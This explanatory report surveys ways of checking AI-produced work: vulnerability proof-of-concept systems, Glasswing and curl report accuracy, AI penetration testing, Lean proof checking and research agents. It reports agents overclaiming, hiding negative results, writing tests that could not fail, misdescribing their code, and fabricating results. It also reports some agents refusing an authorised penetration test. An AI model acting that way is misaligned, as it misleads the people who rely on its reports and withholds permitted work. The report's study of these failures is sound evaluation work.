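The researchers then judged every proof by hand. Each version of ANYPoC in the table used the same underlying agent and model as the row above it.

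| | Valid proof of a true report | Invalid proof of a true report | Gave up on a true report | Rejected a false report | Share of all proofs that were valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43 | 51 | 2 | 4 | 23% |
| ANYPoC with Claude Code | 62 | 6 | 28 | 82 | 76% |
| Codex | 47 | 40 | 9 | 14 | 28% |
| ANYPoC with Codex | 61 | 2 | 33 | 92 | 91% |

Together, the two versions of ANYPoC produced 37% more valid proofs of concept than the plain agents (123 against 90) and rejected 9.7 times as many false reports (174 against 18). The second ratio is somewhat inflated because half of the false reports were ones ANYPoC had already rejected in earlier use and was likely to reject again. The ratio was 7.9 for the other half, which outside users had submitted and developers had rejected. The models used, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, are no longer current.

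Because it is cautious, ANYPoC gave up on 61 of 192 attempts to prove true reports, compared with 11 for the plain agents. Zhao and colleagues therefore accept a valid proof as confirmation that a report is true, but do not conclude that a report is false because it lacks one.

On average, the analyser made 72% of the correct rejections by reading alone, without running the program. The generator made 21% and the checker 7%. The version built on Codex rejected more reports at the reading stage, which made it cheaper but also lost more true reports. Without the checker, people would have had to catch the last few false reports, which had already got past the other two agents, themselves.

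Retrying was a poor substitute for dividing the work this way. Two runs of Claude Code, at about the same total price as one run of ANYPoC, found valid proofs for 56 of the true reports, close to ANYPoC's 62. But people would have had to sort through 366 proofs to find them, compared with 82 for ANYPoC.

Zhao and colleagues also used ANYPoC to look for new bugs in 12 large programs, including Firefox and the database SQLite. A simple bug-reporting agent produced roughly 2,700 reports, most of them wrong or duplicates. With ANYPoC's help, three of the researchers identified 121 new bugs among them. Developers had confirmed 108 of these bugs and fixed 92, and had yet to decide on the other 13. They also adopted 46 of the proofs of concept as regression tests.

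A crash detector would have missed some of these bugs. In Firefox, a fault in the JavaScript engine made certain code slow without causing an error or a wrong answer. ANYPoC proved it by timing two nearly identical loops, which took 165 and 5 milliseconds. Two further reports described real behaviour that turned out to be intended, which running the program could not have shown, but they led the developers to improve the documentation.

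### Checking what an attacker could gain

ANYPoC covers all kinds of bugs, and only two of its 121 bugs had received CVE identifiers, the standard public labels for known vulnerabilities. Shakevsky and colleagues' system, Antiproof, focuses on whether an attacker could use a flaw. It requires two separate proofs. A proof of vulnerability shows a security rule being broken in an instrumented copy of the program. A proof of exploitability shows an attacker gaining a new ability on a realistic installation, such as reading a private file or shutting down a service.

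Each attacker ability has its own oracle, a small program that tests for it. To test whether an attacker could read private files, for example, the oracle puts a random secret in a file and accepts the proof only if the agent returns the secret. The agent can't pass by writing a persuasive report, and its chance of guessing the secret is negligible. People review one oracle for each ability and one test installation for each configuration, so they don't have to review every finding.

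Both systems try to filter out false reports before people read them. ANYPoC's final check is a language model, so it can judge a slow loop as readily as a crash, but it also makes mistakes. Invalid proofs for 18 false reports got past the two versions. Antiproof's final check is an oracle that applies a fixed rule, but it covers only abilities that somebody has written an oracle for.

In a scan of 50 widely used projects, Antiproof flagged 17,574 possible flaws, proved that 1,212 were vulnerabilities and accepted proofs of exploitability for 510. The share of vulnerabilities with an accepted proof of exploitability varied widely between projects. It was 49 of 56 in vLLM, which runs language models, but only 3 of 180 in the operating system FreeBSD. Some of the other 177 may still be exploitable, since a rejected proof shows only that one attempt failed. Shakevsky and colleagues selected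 100 of the 510 for manual review and disclosure, and relied on the oracles' verdicts for the other 410. They had received 12 CVE identifiers when they published.

Those verdicts are only as reliable as the test installations. Language models infer from each project's documentation what an attacker could control, and maintainers may disagree. The oracle for login bypasses detects requests that reach protected parts of a program, so someone must first decide which parts need protection.

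### Two records that seem to disagree

Tests on prepared reports show what a check can do, but maintainers have to deal with whatever reports they receive. Two accounts from 2026 give very different impressions of how accurate AI-written vulnerability reports are.

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partners use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of these high or critical reports.

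The second comes from curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data over the internet. Its maintainers signed up for OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that sends unreviewed reports to projects that ask for them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). In November, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the resulting email, which listed 45 vulnerabilities, along with 23 ordinary bugs that the team had not yet analysed.

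| | Glasswing, May 2026 | curl, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings assessed | 1,752 | 45 |
| Rating before human review | All high or critical | 44 low, 1 medium |
| Source | More than 1,000 projects | One project |
| Who judged them | Security firms, sometimes Anthropic | curl's maintainers |
| Outcome | 1,587 valid (90.6%), of which 1,094 stayed high or critical (62.4% of all) | 5 vulnerabilities (11%), 36 ordinary bugs (80%), 3 not bugs, 1 completely wrong |

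The finding that was completely wrong suggested a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about, according to Stenberg (2026) in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

Both records can be accurate, because the two groups of findings were selected differently. Glasswing's sample contained only findings that the model rated high or critical, and a flaw that really is that serious is almost certainly a vulnerability. Almost all of curl's findings were rated low, which puts them close to the line between a vulnerability and a bug, so a small difference of opinion can change the classification of many of them.

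curl's maintainers had also moved that line. They have been raising the standard for a low-severity vulnerability, and now class more of the far-fetched cases as ordinary bugs. Stenberg does not estimate how many of the 36 would have counted under the old standard. For comparison, about 43% of vulnerability reports to curl earlier in 2026 turned out to be ordinary bugs.

The results also depend on the code being scanned. Stenberg told CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, that developers had rewritten or altered each line of curl at least four times on average, and had already used AI tools to find and fix hundreds of bugs. Any bugs that remain are likely to be minor. Garrity reports that an earlier scan of curl with Mythos Preview produced five findings, which on review turned out to be one confirmed vulnerability, one ordinary bug and three false positives.

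Of curl's 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, whether or not it was a vulnerability. Counted this way, the result is almost the same as Glasswing's 90.6%, and much of the disagreement disappears. The match may be a coincidence, because the security firms were judging whether each finding was a valid vulnerability. Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but classified far too many problems as vulnerabilities.

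Neither figure is strong evidence about findings that nobody has checked. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 findings and estimated that nearly 3,900 were high or critical. That estimate is sound only if the assessed findings were typical of the rest. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports a warning from Echo, a software security company, that the findings sent for review were unlikely to be a random sample. If reviewers got the most promising ones first, the true total would be lower.

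### Why models overstate severity

Models are worse at judging how serious a flaw is than at judging whether it is real. In Anthropic's May figures, nearly a third of the valid findings (493 of 1,587) lost their high or critical rating. Help Net Security compares ratings for the 27 findings that had received CVE identifiers by then. The last column shows the ratings after independent scoring and assessment by the maintainers.

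| Severity | Mythos Preview's rating | Rating after human assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

The two ratings differed for 14 of the 27 flaws, and the model's was too high in 13 of those. Maintainers had accepted and published all 27, so overrating is a separate problem from false reports.

One of the flaws was in Temporal Server, which coordinates long-running jobs. The model rated it critical, but the maintainers gave it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. How likely an attacker is to have one depends on how people run the software, which is hard to tell from the source code. People also disagree about severity. The model rated a flaw in the storage system MinIO critical, a security firm rated it high, and the maintainers settled on medium.

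Later figures show a similar gap. Of the findings that had both ratings in September, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers who took reports in the order of Claude's ratings would therefore often start with the wrong ones. In *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026), curl's lead developer agrees that AI is bad at judging severity and at telling bugs from vulnerabilities, but adds that human reporters are too.

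### From findings to fixes

By November, Glasswing's total had grown faster than people could check it. Anthropic (2026) gives these counts on its public dashboard as of 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

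Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as every distinct crash or hypothesis about a vulnerability that Claude produced, before any triage, so they are a very mixed group. Reviewers had seen about 17% of them. Not all reports went through the stages in order, because 3,225 went directly from Anthropic to maintainers and may contain false positives. A maintainer's acknowledgement shows that they received a report, not that they agree with it.

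The share of reviewed findings that were valid had risen to 94.2%. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, questions that figure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 1,654 findings marked as duplicates and 419 withdrawn in Anthropic's more detailed public ledger. A duplicate can still be a real flaw, so counting it as valid is reasonable when measuring the model's accuracy, but another report doesn't help a maintainer who already knows about the flaw. The withdrawn findings are more worrying, although some may have come from the reports that no firm had reviewed.

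VulnCheck also counted 217 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, compared with 629 on the dashboard. Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September. The ledger covers only part of what Claude has found, and Anthropic said in May that it was probably missing fixes made without a public advisory. By either count, most reported findings remained unfixed.

Anthropic and the maintainers largely agree about the cause. In May, Anthropic wrote that people's capacity to triage, report and patch flaws had become the bottleneck, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios (*AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026) that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week, but some were now getting hundreds at once. Many of the senders could not answer questions about the flaws they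 claimed to have found. Most of the people handling these reports are unpaid volunteers, according to Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA*.

Stenberg wrote in October that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that AI had been involved in all of the hundreds of reports curl had recently received. These were typically accurate and often came with good proofs of concept. The difficulty now is the number of correct reports, many of which are long and describe problems no user has ever run into. Stenberg values the fixes from OSS Scanner, but says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

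GitHub and its parent company Microsoft tried sending fewer reports and doing more of the work first. Their pilot used MDASH. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Microsoft brings AI vulnerability-hunting tool to government cloud*, describes MDASH as teams of AI agents that find flaws and test whether attackers could exploit them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that the pilot reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects.

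A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), describes how a Microsoft model scanned the code, a GitHub team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a fix before contacting the maintainers. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of the fixes had reached users in official releases.

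That share is much higher than Glasswing's 629 out of 5,087, which supports the idea that maintainers act on reports that have been checked and include a proposed fix. The comparison is loose, though, because the pilot covered only six projects, all recipients of a GitHub security fund, and the companies could give each one far more attention. We also can't tell from the 99 reports how many real flaws were among the thousands of findings the pilot left out. ANYPoC's researchers could count the true reports it gave up on because they already knew which reports were true.

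A maintainer of Netty, one of the six projects, said that finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck and that fixing them depended on maintainers' limited time. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the wait before Anthropic makes a flaw public from the usual 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for all others. A flaw wrongly rated high or critical could therefore leave a maintainer 15 fewer days to fix it, unless somebody corrects the rating first.

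## Penetration tests and the report that finds nothing

A client whose penetration test finds nothing has no reported weakness to check, unlike a maintainer who receives a vulnerability report. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of authorised break-in as a search in which testers survey the system widely, follow promising paths in depth, and keep deciding which ones to give up. They can't tell when they have found the last weakness, so in practice the test ends when the time or money runs out, usually after one or two weeks.

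### Flags and open tests

Researchers often measure hacking skill with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the organisers hide a secret string, called the flag, behind a weakness. Submitting the flag is a very good oracle for success, because the string is practically impossible to guess. An agent can also use the flag to decide when to stop. If it hasn't found the flag, it hasn't finished, because the organisers made sure the exercise has a solution. But as Deng and colleagues point out, a real system may have no exploitable weakness.

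Scoring a capture-the-flag exercise by its flag tests only whether an agent can exploit the weaknesses on the route to that flag. For *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) had security researchers list every vulnerability in one such exercise that belonged in a professional report, and the researchers found 20. Under the original scoring, an agent that captured the flag would have got full marks without reporting the other weaknesses.

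### What an empty report can mean

One reproducible finding proves that a system has a weakness. An empty report is much weaker evidence that it has none, because the search may have been too shallow or the test may never have run properly.

The Stanford-led study *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2026) tested several agents on a university network where ten professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities. Three of the agents reported none, because Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and Incalmo stalled at an early stage. Someone who saw only the number of findings could not have told these results from those of a completed test on a secure network.

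Suppose that half of all systems like the client's have a serious flaw, that one test in five fails to run properly, and that a test that runs properly finds such a flaw 80% of the time. By Bayes' rule, an empty report lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 26%. If the client can confirm that the test ran properly, the chance falls to 17%. If the client learns that it did not, the chance is still 50%.

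A log of the machines an agent reached and the kinds of test it completed is therefore useful evidence of coverage. It can expose a failed run and show which parts of the system nobody examined. The harness should produce the log, because agents often claim to have reviewed files they never opened. But a log can't show that the agent would have recognised a weakness in the places it did examine, so the 80% in the example must come from another source.

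### Agents and professionals on the same network

The university network had about 8,000 machines on 12 subnets and was in use during the test. Each professional received $2,000 and was asked for at least ten hours of work. Lin and colleagues also tested six existing combinations of agent and model, and two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor gives tasks to subagents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submission. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

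| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 | 97% |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 9 | 82% |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Claude Code, MAPTA and Incalmo | 0 | 0 | – |

The researchers worked with the university's IT staff to triage the findings. They scored each valid one for severity and technical difficulty, giving more credit for demonstrating a weakness than for only confirming that the conditions for it were present. The better version of ARTEMIS came second on this score, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It would have come third on the number of valid findings, because two people found 13 each. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that such scoring is subjective, and that rewarding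 difficulty departs from normal practice, which favours weaknesses that are easy to exploit.

Some of the false reports came from misreading a success signal. ARTEMIS reported that it had logged in with default passwords because the server's response code meant "OK", but the login had failed and the server had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen this immediately. An agent can usually tell whether an attempt to gain access has worked, but here too it sometimes mistakes a failure for a success.

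ARTEMIS also missed vulnerabilities on machines it had examined. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a remote-access tool with a graphical interface. ARTEMIS, which worked from the command line, reported minor configuration problems in the same tool and moved on. A coverage log would have listed that tool as tested. The professionals gave up on an old server whose web page would not load in modern browsers, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in.

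The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found, and up to two hours for each attempt. With the most detailed hints, it found three of the four. With the two vaguest kinds of hint, one of which only named the machine, it succeeded in one of eight attempts, though the paper's text and table are inconsistent about that success. In six of the seven failures, it submitted other findings instead. Lin and colleagues conclude that ARTEMIS had the technical skill but often failed to recognise what it was looking at. An agent like this could examine every machine on a network and still leave serious weaknesses out of its report.

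Professionals also miss many vulnerabilities. The best of them found 13 of the 49, or 27%, and most of the others were each found by only one or two people. But the professionals kept submitting findings throughout their allotted time, whereas Codex reported that it was finished after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after just under two hours.

The models are now old, and the study was too small for firm comparisons. The IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked, so the results don't show whether the agents could have escaped detection.

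### Knowing when to leave a path

Testers have to decide when to abandon a path long before they decide when to end the test. Deng and colleagues studied why agents do this badly. They found 28 penetration-testing systems built on language models, 10 of which met their criteria, and ran five of those 10 on three benchmarks. Two researchers then read 200 failed runs.

In 42% of the failures, the agent lacked a capability it needed. It might choose a sensible approach but not have the right tool, use a tool wrongly or misread its output. Engineers can fix much of this. When the researchers gave one system the documentation it lacked, it completed 38% of web challenges, up from 27%.

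The other 58% of failures persisted even with adequate tools. Some agents forgot a password they had discovered earlier, some committed to one path before looking for easier ones, and some kept gathering information but never acted on it. These failures were more common on longer tasks. Better tools resolved 68% of failures on exercises of one to three steps, but 79% of failures persisted on a simulated company network where an attack took five to ten steps.

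Deng and colleagues trace the persistent failures to one missing ability: the agents could not tell whether a path would take 3 steps or 30. Their own agent, PentestGPT v2, therefore gives each path a difficulty score,

difficulty = 0.3*h* + 0.3(1 − *e*) + 0.2*m* + 0.2(1 − *w*).

Here *h* is the estimated number of steps left, scaled from 0 to 1 against the other open paths, and *e* is the strength of the evidence. *m* is the share of the context window already used, and *w* is the success rate of earlier attempts on the path, adjusted so that a few failures don't reduce it to zero. The agent drops a path whose score stays above 0.8 after three attempts.

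For example, an agent might have a speculative lead (*e* = 0.3) with the longest estimated route (*h* = 1) and three failed attempts (*w* = 0.2 with the usual adjustment). If half the context window is full, the score is 0.77 and the agent keeps the lead. If the window is 70% full, the score is 0.81 and the agent can drop it. The target is the same in both cases, so an abandoned path partly reflects the agent's own limits.

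The estimate of remaining steps is also rough. In a pilot with GPT-4o, it was off by 4.2 steps on average, but it ranked paths fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.71), so the formula uses it to compare paths with one another and doesn't use the raw number.

Adding the difficulty estimates cut the rate of persistent failures from 58% to 27%. On the simulated company network, the complete PentestGPT v2 broke into up to four of the five machines, compared with at most two for earlier systems. But every benchmark task had a solution, and the agent's search ends only when it reaches its goal or uses up its budget. It can decide that one path isn't worth pursuing, but it has no way to conclude that the system is secure.

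### Counting findings over repeated runs

Conde and colleagues evaluate agents by what they report instead of by whether they reach a set goal. They used three deliberately vulnerable applications, in which experts had listed 108 vulnerabilities. A language model compares each of an agent's findings with the list and marks every entry the finding might match. A matching algorithm then pairs findings with entries so that each known vulnerability counts only once. If an agent reports one flaw three times, it gets credit for one discovery and the other two reports count as duplicates. On 50 findings that experts had already judged, the chosen model made about one mistake.

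The list is a hidden grader, and it may be incomplete. If an agent finds a real vulnerability that the experts missed, it counts as a false positive until somebody reviews it and adds it to the list. Recall, the share of vulnerabilities found, has the same limitation because it covers only known vulnerabilities.

The researchers ran nine combinations of agent and model three times on each application. None found everything in a single run. They then combined the three runs, as a client who orders repeated tests would. For the agent Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6, this nearly doubled recall while precision stayed fairly high. For PentAGI with the same model, false positives accumulated so quickly that its combined score was worse than its average for a single run. (The score gives more weight to precision than to recall.)

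Suppose, for example, that each run reports 10 real vulnerabilities and 5 false ones, and the false ones are different every time. If the real ones are also different every time, three runs produce 30 real findings and 15 false ones, and precision stays at 67%. If every run finds the same 10 real vulnerabilities, the total is 10 real findings and 15 false ones, and precision drops to 40%. Repeating runs helps most when the agent finds new real vulnerabilities each time but reports the same false ones.

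As with repeated passes over the same code, a second empty report hardly lowers the risk of a missed vulnerability unless the agent searches differently the second time.

### What later searches found in curl

Clean reports can rarely be checked afterwards, but curl's maintainers publish each confirmed vulnerability with the versions it affects. Their records can be used to follow up the Mythos Preview scan that led to only one confirmed vulnerability, rated low. The maintainers received the results in May 2026, and Stenberg described them in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The agent reviewed source code, so it could read everything, unlike most penetration testers. The scan's report listed all three major versions of the web protocol HTTP as covered and included the line "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found."

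Stenberg warned at the time that there were more bugs to find. Somebody reported another vulnerability two days after the scan's results arrived, according to curl's June advisories (2026). By late May the maintainers had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication, a record for the project, as Stenberg reported in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026).

curl's own table now lists 46 vulnerabilities in version 8.20.0, which came out a week before the maintainers received the scan's results. One of them is the scan's own discovery, so the scan apparently missed about 45. The figure is approximate because the scan examined a development copy of the code and not the release itself. Some of the 45 may also have been in the maintainers' queue already.

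Of the first 18 flaws that curl published for that version, 14 were rated low severity and 4 medium. But the titles of three describe memory-safety errors, and the scan had found no errors of that kind. A more serious flaw followed in October, which Stenberg (2026), in *A UAF turned RCE*, calls one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. It is a memory-safety error in the HTTP/2 upload code, which the scan had listed as covered. In rare circumstances, an attacker could use it to run their own code. Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026) gives the affected versions as 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, so the flaw was already there in May.

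AI played a large part in the later discoveries. curl's advisory data credits "Luna with Claude" and Anthropic with finding one of the October flaws, which had been in the code since version 7.86.0. It credits at least six others to a researcher at Aisle, a company whose AI tool had already scanned curl before May. Comparing the May scan with the later discoveries is a little unfair to the scan, which was one search, while the discoveries came from five months of work by many people, some of them probably using newer models. But a reader of the scan's report in May could not have known how much those people would find.

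curl's table lists no vulnerabilities for version 8.23.0, released on 14 October. Two days later, the maintainers had confirmed five, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, and in November they confirmed another five among the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner. curl normally publishes vulnerabilities only when it releases the version that fixes them, so the table will show zero until then.

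## Research without a known answer

Often only later work can test a research result, as with the May scan of curl, because nobody knows the right answer when the research ends. The main exception is mathematics written for a proof checker, which can test a complete result in minutes or hours.

### What a proof checker settles

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days before Alpöge released the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any such proof. Machines can answer three of them: whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem, and whether every step is valid. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, dozens of people compiled the code for the Riemann proof and got the same exported proof. The checkers then worked from that export, so malicious code hidden in the source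 files could not interfere with them.

The remaining question is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, and people have to answer it. For the Riemann hypothesis they had only a line or two to read. It concerns the zeta function, ζ, and holds that for every complex number *s*,

if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is ½.

Even a statement this short can contain a mistake. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Lean's main library, Mathlib, gives it an arbitrary one (about −0.977). *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes this part of the library, which David Loeffler and Michael Stoll built. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, Loeffler's first version of the statement left out the condition *s* ≠ 1, until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg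 pointed out the problem. The condition makes no difference because the arbitrary value isn't 0, but if it had been 0, the formal statement without the condition would have been false for a reason unrelated to the Riemann hypothesis.

A statement that is weaker than intended is more dangerous than one that is accidentally false, because its proof will compile, while no proof of a false statement will. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to settle a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw only that it compiled might assume it did.

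The amount people have to read also varies greatly. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of those definitions carefully, and he considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

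### When the checker itself is wrong

Proof checkers can have bugs too, and as in Knight and Leveson's experiment, a second program helps only if its mistakes are different. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the false proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so the current version would have rejected the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developers had copied that part of the kernel's design.

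Lean's developers fixed the kernel within hours of the report and have since added checkers that come with a proof that they are correct. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026) notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that a bug in the compiler could still undermine it, so Lean also includes a translation of it into another programming language. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof.

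Some people worried that agents would look for bugs in the checker when they couldn't prove a theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an agent try this without being asked to.

A checker also doesn't explain a proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide, reduces the argument to thirteen intermediate claims but does not yet prove any of them in full. Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but do not yet understand why.

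### A hundred research tasks

Empirical research has nothing comparable to a kernel. Ding and colleagues examined 24 research systems, nine of which could run the whole cycle of proposing, testing and revising ideas. Seven of the nine did this only by mechanically rerunning experiments. The eighth had a check that its developers described but nobody outside had confirmed. The ninth had an externally validated check, but that system predates language-model agents.

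*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces AutoResearchEval, a set of 100 tasks based on published research, to study how agents fail at this kind of work. Each task gives the agent what earlier work had established and what remained puzzling, but not how the published study resolved the puzzle. The agent then has to plan the research, read the literature, run experiments, write a report and review its own work.

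Seventy of the tasks are open-ended in the sense used here, because the published answer is a qualitative finding and the agent gets no feedback on whether it is getting closer. The other 30 have a measurable target, such as a published score to beat.

It is tempting to compare failure rates on the two sets and blame any difference on the missing target. Fei and colleagues deliberately avoid this, because only some kinds of research produce a measurable target. Tasks about explaining a mechanism, reconciling conflicting results or overturning a consensus appear only in the open-ended set. The two sets also cover different mixes of scientific fields, so a difference in failures could come from the subject matter. (The higher hacking rates that another study found on open-ended research tasks are hard to interpret for the same reason.)

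Eight combinations of harness and model each ran every task once, for a total of 800 runs averaging 92 steps each. Experts read complete runs and sorted the failures they saw into 45 patterns. A model judge then looked for every pattern in every run and recorded 12,712 instances, or about 16 per run. The patterns below were among the most frequent.

| What the agent did | Runs, out of 800 | Share |
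|---|---|---|
| Found a critical flaw in its own work but left the conclusion unchanged | 660 | 82.5% |
| Overclaimed and hid negative results | 625 | 78.1% |
| Drew a conclusion that its method did not support | 620 | 77.5% |
| Described a method that its code did not carry out | 577 | 72.1% |
| Took a shortcut, such as a test that could not fail | 552 | 69.0% |
| Replaced the required measure with another one | 545 | 68.1% |

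Crashes and other engineering problems made up only 7.9% of the instances.

### Flaws that agents find and ignore

According to Fei and colleagues, most of these failures happen because the agents do not check what they produced against what they found, revise it when the two disagree, or ask whether their method was sound. The evidence against an agent's claim is often in a file the agent created.

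In one run, an agent compared a simple, interpretable model with a neural network for forecasting the energy use of heating and cooling systems. In its report's abstract, the agent stated that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the neural network had barely learned anything. It explained under 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent noted that such networks typically explain more than 60%. In the report's review section, the agent called its main finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the network or added a basic comparison, but it did neither and left the abstract unchanged.

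This agent's own review reached the right verdict, but nothing in the system required the agent to change its report. Fei and colleagues suggest that a harness could reject a report until the agent fixes either the result or the claim. They did not test this, and an agent might respond by writing milder reviews. The requirement also would not help an agent that never considered a second hypothesis, because the record would contain nothing to compare with the first.

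The researchers attribute the problem to the models because the same patterns recurred in all eight combinations of model and harness. The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. Six of the eight combinations used Claude Code, and no model ran in more than one harness, so the experiment could not separate the model's effect on the results from the harness's. The agents also had fixed limits on time and tokens, which may have led some of them to stop early.

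### How far to trust the judge

All these counts depend on the judge, which could open the agent's code, data and logs as well as its report. Fei and colleagues compared its decisions with those of experts on 50 runs, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often two judges would agree if each marked patterns at its usual rate but at random. A kappa of 0 means the judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree.

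The judge agreed with the experts on 92.1% of decisions about whether a run showed a particular pattern. Much of this agreement could arise by chance, because most patterns are absent from most runs. The reported kappa of 0.75 implies chance agreement of about 68%, so the judge gained 24 of the 32 percentage points available above chance. A simpler judge, which read only the transcript and answered in a single call, agreed on 84.6% of decisions and had a kappa of 0.53.

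Access to the files probably accounts for much of the difference, since a judge can't tell from a report alone that the code did something other than what the report describes. But the better judge also had a detailed checklist and a program that sent back weak analyses, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the files.

The experts reached a kappa of 0.85 with one another after five rounds of refining the definitions on the same 50 runs, so they may agree less on new runs. The judge's reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that it marked about 10 patterns per run in the sample, compared with 16 across all 800 runs. This unexplained gap could come from how the researchers calculated the averages, but it is a reason to treat the counts in the table as approximate.

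### From invented results to misplaced ones

Early research agents often reported results that did not exist. For *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) collected 201 machine-learning research tasks and had Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten of them. The agent produced fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of cases, often after its code had failed to run.

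Chen (2025), in *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)*, tested an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight tasks. When the system relied only on prompts telling the agent to reflect on and criticise its work, the agent claimed success on all eight, and a program could verify none of the claims. However, the program looked for logged evidence, and this version of the system did not require the agent to log its experiments, so some of the claims may have been true.

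Chen's remedy was to make the agent specify in advance what evidence would prove success, then use a program to look for it. The program checks that the experiment finished and that the required files exist. With only this final check, two of the eight tasks failed verification. When the system also checked the criteria before each run, seven tasks passed, and it blocked the eighth because its criteria were malformed. These checks need few resources and catch unsupported claims of success, but they can't show that a finding is true. In Chen's training example, any validation loss between 0 and 5 would count as success.

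The best recent models seem to invent results less often. In Fei and colleagues' runs, the judge found invented results in 3 of 100 for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, and in 36 of 100 for Qwen3.7-Max. Claims without adequate support were about equally common in all eight combinations. MLR-Bench used a broader definition of failure, so comparing its figures with these doesn't measure a trend. However, a study of individual numbers also suggests that invention is no longer the main problem.

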